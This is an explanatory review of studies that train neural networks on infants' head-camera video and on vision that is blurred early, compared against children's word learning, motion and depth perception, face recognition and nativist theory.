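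| Training material | Match between words and images | Contrastive network | Generative network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's head-camera video (BabyView) | 0.012 | 53.6% | 50.5% |
| Adults' head-camera video | 0.017 | 50.8% | 49.3% |
| Instructional video | 0.193 | 56.1% | 51.5% |
| Captioned photographs | 0.916 | 66.5% | 61.9% |
| Captioned photographs, 75% of captions shuffled | – | 61.2% | 50.9% |
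| Captioned photographs, all captions shuffled | – | 48.8% | 49.4% |

Lin and colleagues attribute the failure to the loose connection between what children hear and what they see. When a parent says "shall we go to the park?" in the kitchen, nothing in view matches the words. Shuffling the captions showed that this connection matters, but the contrastive network still scored 61.2% with three-quarters of its captions mismatched, well above its score with either head-camera collection. Something else about the photographs must help too, such as their sharpness, their variety or their longer captions.

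The two studies of word learning conflict less than they seem to, because Vong and colleagues mainly tested common words on scenes from the home where the network had learned them, while the newer benchmark also covers rare words, grammar and unfamiliar images. Children do learn language from such input, but they also have information that the networks lacked. Lin and colleagues list gaze, pointing and the effects of actions among the possible missing signals. Ullman's model of hands and gaze shows how an infant might begin to use gaze.

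### A network that predicts what moved

Aw and colleagues focused on abilities that do not need words, such as following movement and judging depth. Their Zero-shot World Model is a vision transformer that learns to predict one video frame from an earlier one. "Zero-shot" means it then performs other tasks without training on them.

The two frames are 150 to 450 milliseconds apart, and the network divides each into 1,024 patches of 8 by 8 pixels. It receives the whole first frame, $f_1$, but only a random 10% of the patches of the second, $f_2$. Training adjusts the weights $\Theta$ to minimise the average error

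$$\left\|f_2-\Psi_\Theta\!\left(f_1,f_2^{\text{masked}}\right)\right\|^2,$$

where $\Psi_\Theta$ is the network's prediction and $f_2^{\text{masked}}$ is the second frame with 90% of it hidden.

About 100 small patches cannot show what everything in a scene looks like, so the network has to take appearance from the first frame and use the patches to work out what moved. For example, if one patch shows that part of a cup has shifted 12 pixels to the right, the network can redraw the whole cup shifted by the same amount. This takes very few patches. On a separate set of videos, revealing 1% of the patches removed 65% of the prediction error, and revealing 10% removed 90%.

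To use the trained network for a task, the researchers change its input slightly and measure how the prediction changes. To follow a point, they paint a white dot on it in the first frame and find where the dot appears in the predicted second frame. To judge depth, they use images from two cameras side by side, because a nearby point shifts more between the two images than a distant one.

To find an object's outline, the researchers move one patch of the object by about 30 pixels and let the network predict the rest of the scene. Whatever moves with the patch belongs to the object. They keep the corners of the image fixed because the network might otherwise treat the change as camera movement. They repeat this in eight directions and combine the results.

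Aw and colleagues trained the network on 868 hours of BabyView video from 34 children, which is about 87 days of waking life. The next table compares the billion-weight version with a network of the same design trained on 7,000 hours of more varied video. It also includes V-JEPA2, a Meta model that predicts features of the hidden parts of a video instead of their pixels. The last column gives the best specialised system that received the same kind of input.

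| Task | Children's video | Varied video | V-JEPA2 on children's video | Specialised system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a point between two frames | 65.0% | 74.0% | 21.5% | 62.5% |
| Judging which of two points is farther away | 89.3% | 96.1% | 68.0% | 100% |
| Outlining objects (overlap with the correct outline) | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Predicting what a moving hand does to objects | 95% | 100% | 37% | – |

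The network trained on children's video came close to systems trained with labels, or beat them, on two of the three tasks where such systems exist, though on outlining this is true only in comparison with systems other than the best. Some of the tests are small. The depth test has only 103 pairs of points, and a smaller version of the network, with 170 million weights, got five more right than the large one.

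Training on 132 hours of video from a single child aged 9 to 30 months, equal to about 13 days of waking life, gave similar results on most tasks. The researchers also presented the child's video once in order of age, shuffling clips only within periods of up to a day. Performance stayed about the same, although networks often forget what they learned earlier when the training material changes.

Abilities developed at different rates. Performance on depth reached 80% of its eventual improvement after 4.6% of training, on the effects of hands after 8.7%, on following points after 17.4%, and on outlining objects after about 70%. Aw and colleagues warn that this order partly reflects how hard each test is, and nobody has given infants matching tests.

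### How much the readout contributes

V-JEPA2 may have learned more from children's video than its low scores suggest, because the researchers tested it with a simpler readout. It has no equivalent of the dot or the moved patch, so they looked for similar features in different patches instead. When they used this method on the smaller version of their own network, its accuracy at following points fell from 61.6% to 52.6%. Hiding 90% of both frames during training also lowered accuracy, to 54.2% with the original readout and 34.4% with the simpler one.

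With the simpler readout, the world model still followed points much better than a DINOv3 network trained on the same children's video, which reached 34.9%. But it was worse at outlining objects, with an overlap of 0.42 compared with DINOv3's 0.48, so its earlier advantage on that task came from the readout.

Brain predictivity avoids these task-specific readouts because every network gets the same kind of fitted readout. Aw and colleagues used human fMRI responses and recordings from macaque neurons to measure how much predictivity each design lost when trained on children's video instead of its usual data. On average across the higher visual areas, the smaller world model lost 2.1% and the larger one 1.5%, while V-JEPA2 lost 10.4%. V-JEPA2's loss grew from 3.4% in human V1 to 16.2% in the highest human visual areas.

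The difference looks larger in these percentages than in the final scores. On a scale where 1 is the highest score that noise in the recordings should allow, V-JEPA2 fell from 1.07 to 0.96, and the smaller world model fell from 0.99 to 0.97. After training on children's video, the two were almost equal. The switch was also a bigger cut in training data for V-JEPA2, whose usual training set contains over a million hours of video, compared with 7,000 for the world model. The result shows that the world model is robust to a change in training data, but it hardly shows that children's video makes it much more brain-like than V-JEPA2.

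### Innate programs, learned content

Aw and colleagues call their position "architectural nativism", a term from Jeffrey Elman and colleagues' 1996 book *Rethinking Innateness*. On this view, the architecture, the learning rule and the readout programs are innate, while everything the network represents about the world comes from experience. The programs are short enough to pass through Zador's genomic bottleneck. The researchers suggest that evolution could have built these programs as fixed circuits, but they allow that a child might learn them.

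A readout program contains no picture of a cup or a hand, but it does contain some knowledge about the world. The outlining program treats whatever moves together as one object, which is close to one of Spelke's core knowledge principles and to the cue infants used in the rod experiments. The depth program assumes that a larger shift between the two eyes means a nearer point. Aw and colleagues compare these programs to instructions without examples. A nativist could reply that an instruction for finding objects is itself a small piece of innate content, in the form of a procedure.

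The experiment narrows the disagreement. A child's ordinary surroundings contain enough information for a learner that starts with these programs to learn a lot about motion, depth and contact between objects, without a more detailed innate theory of any of them. But nobody has looked for such programs in an infant's brain, and moving an imaginary patch in eight directions may have no biological counterpart.

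Aw and colleagues also state several limits of the model. It does not learn categories or the names of things. It makes a single prediction, so when several outcomes are possible, it produces a blurred average of them. It also sees only two frames at a time and has no memory of earlier ones, so the researchers did not test it on object permanence, the ability for which the chick experiments give the best evidence of innate knowledge.

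### Blur before detail

A head camera records equally sharp images whether the child wearing it is five months or three years old, but the younger child sees less sharply. The narrowest stripes a newborn can see are dozens of times wider than those an adult can see, and its colour vision is weak. Sharpness and colour vision both improve quickly over the first months, so an infant sees blurred, nearly colourless images first and sharp, colourful ones later.

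In 2018, Lukas Vogelsang, Pawan Sinha and colleagues proposed that seeing blurred images before sharp ones is useful. A blurred face has no fine detail, so a learner has to rely on the arrangement of its larger parts. Children whose cataracts are removed late miss this stage, because their vision soon after surgery is already sharper than a newborn's. To test the idea, the researchers trained convolutional networks to recognise faces. Networks trained on blurred images and then on sharp ones developed filters for coarser patterns, and recognised faces over a wider range of blur, than networks trained only on sharp images or in the reverse order.

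The benefit of starting with blurred images may not apply to everything a child sees. In 2021, Hojin Jang and Frank Tong confirmed it for faces, but networks trained on blurred pictures of objects lost their tolerance of blur when they were then trained on sharp ones. Fine detail was apparently so useful for naming objects that learning to use it replaced what the networks had learned from the blurred pictures.

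Colour may work in a similar way. In 2024, Marin Vogelsang and colleagues reported that children who gained sight late through Project Prakash recognised coloured pictures almost as well as other children, but had much more trouble when the colour was removed. Networks trained on colour images from the start depended on colour in the same way, while networks trained first on grey images and then on colour ones were less affected by its removal.

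Zejin Lu, Tim Kietzmann and colleagues combined several of these changes in 2025. They used decades of measurements of human vision to work out how acuity, contrast sensitivity and colour vision improve from birth to adulthood, then altered a network's training images to match. The resulting networks relied more on shape and less on texture than ordinary ones, and were more robust to corrupted images and adversarial attacks. The method required no change to the architecture and no additional photographs.

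A bias of this kind requires very little genetic information, because the genome only has to specify an eye that matures slowly, not any individual filters. The networks show that poor early vision could help an infant, but evolution may not have favoured it for that reason, since an eye may take time to grow anyway.

The findings of Le Grand and colleagues, who tested people treated for cataracts in infancy, partly fit the account. These people missed the period when vision is blurriest, and they later had difficulty judging the spacing of facial features, which survives blurring. But they also missed months of seeing faces, which could also explain the difficulty. Separating the two explanations would require infants who saw faces sharply from birth.
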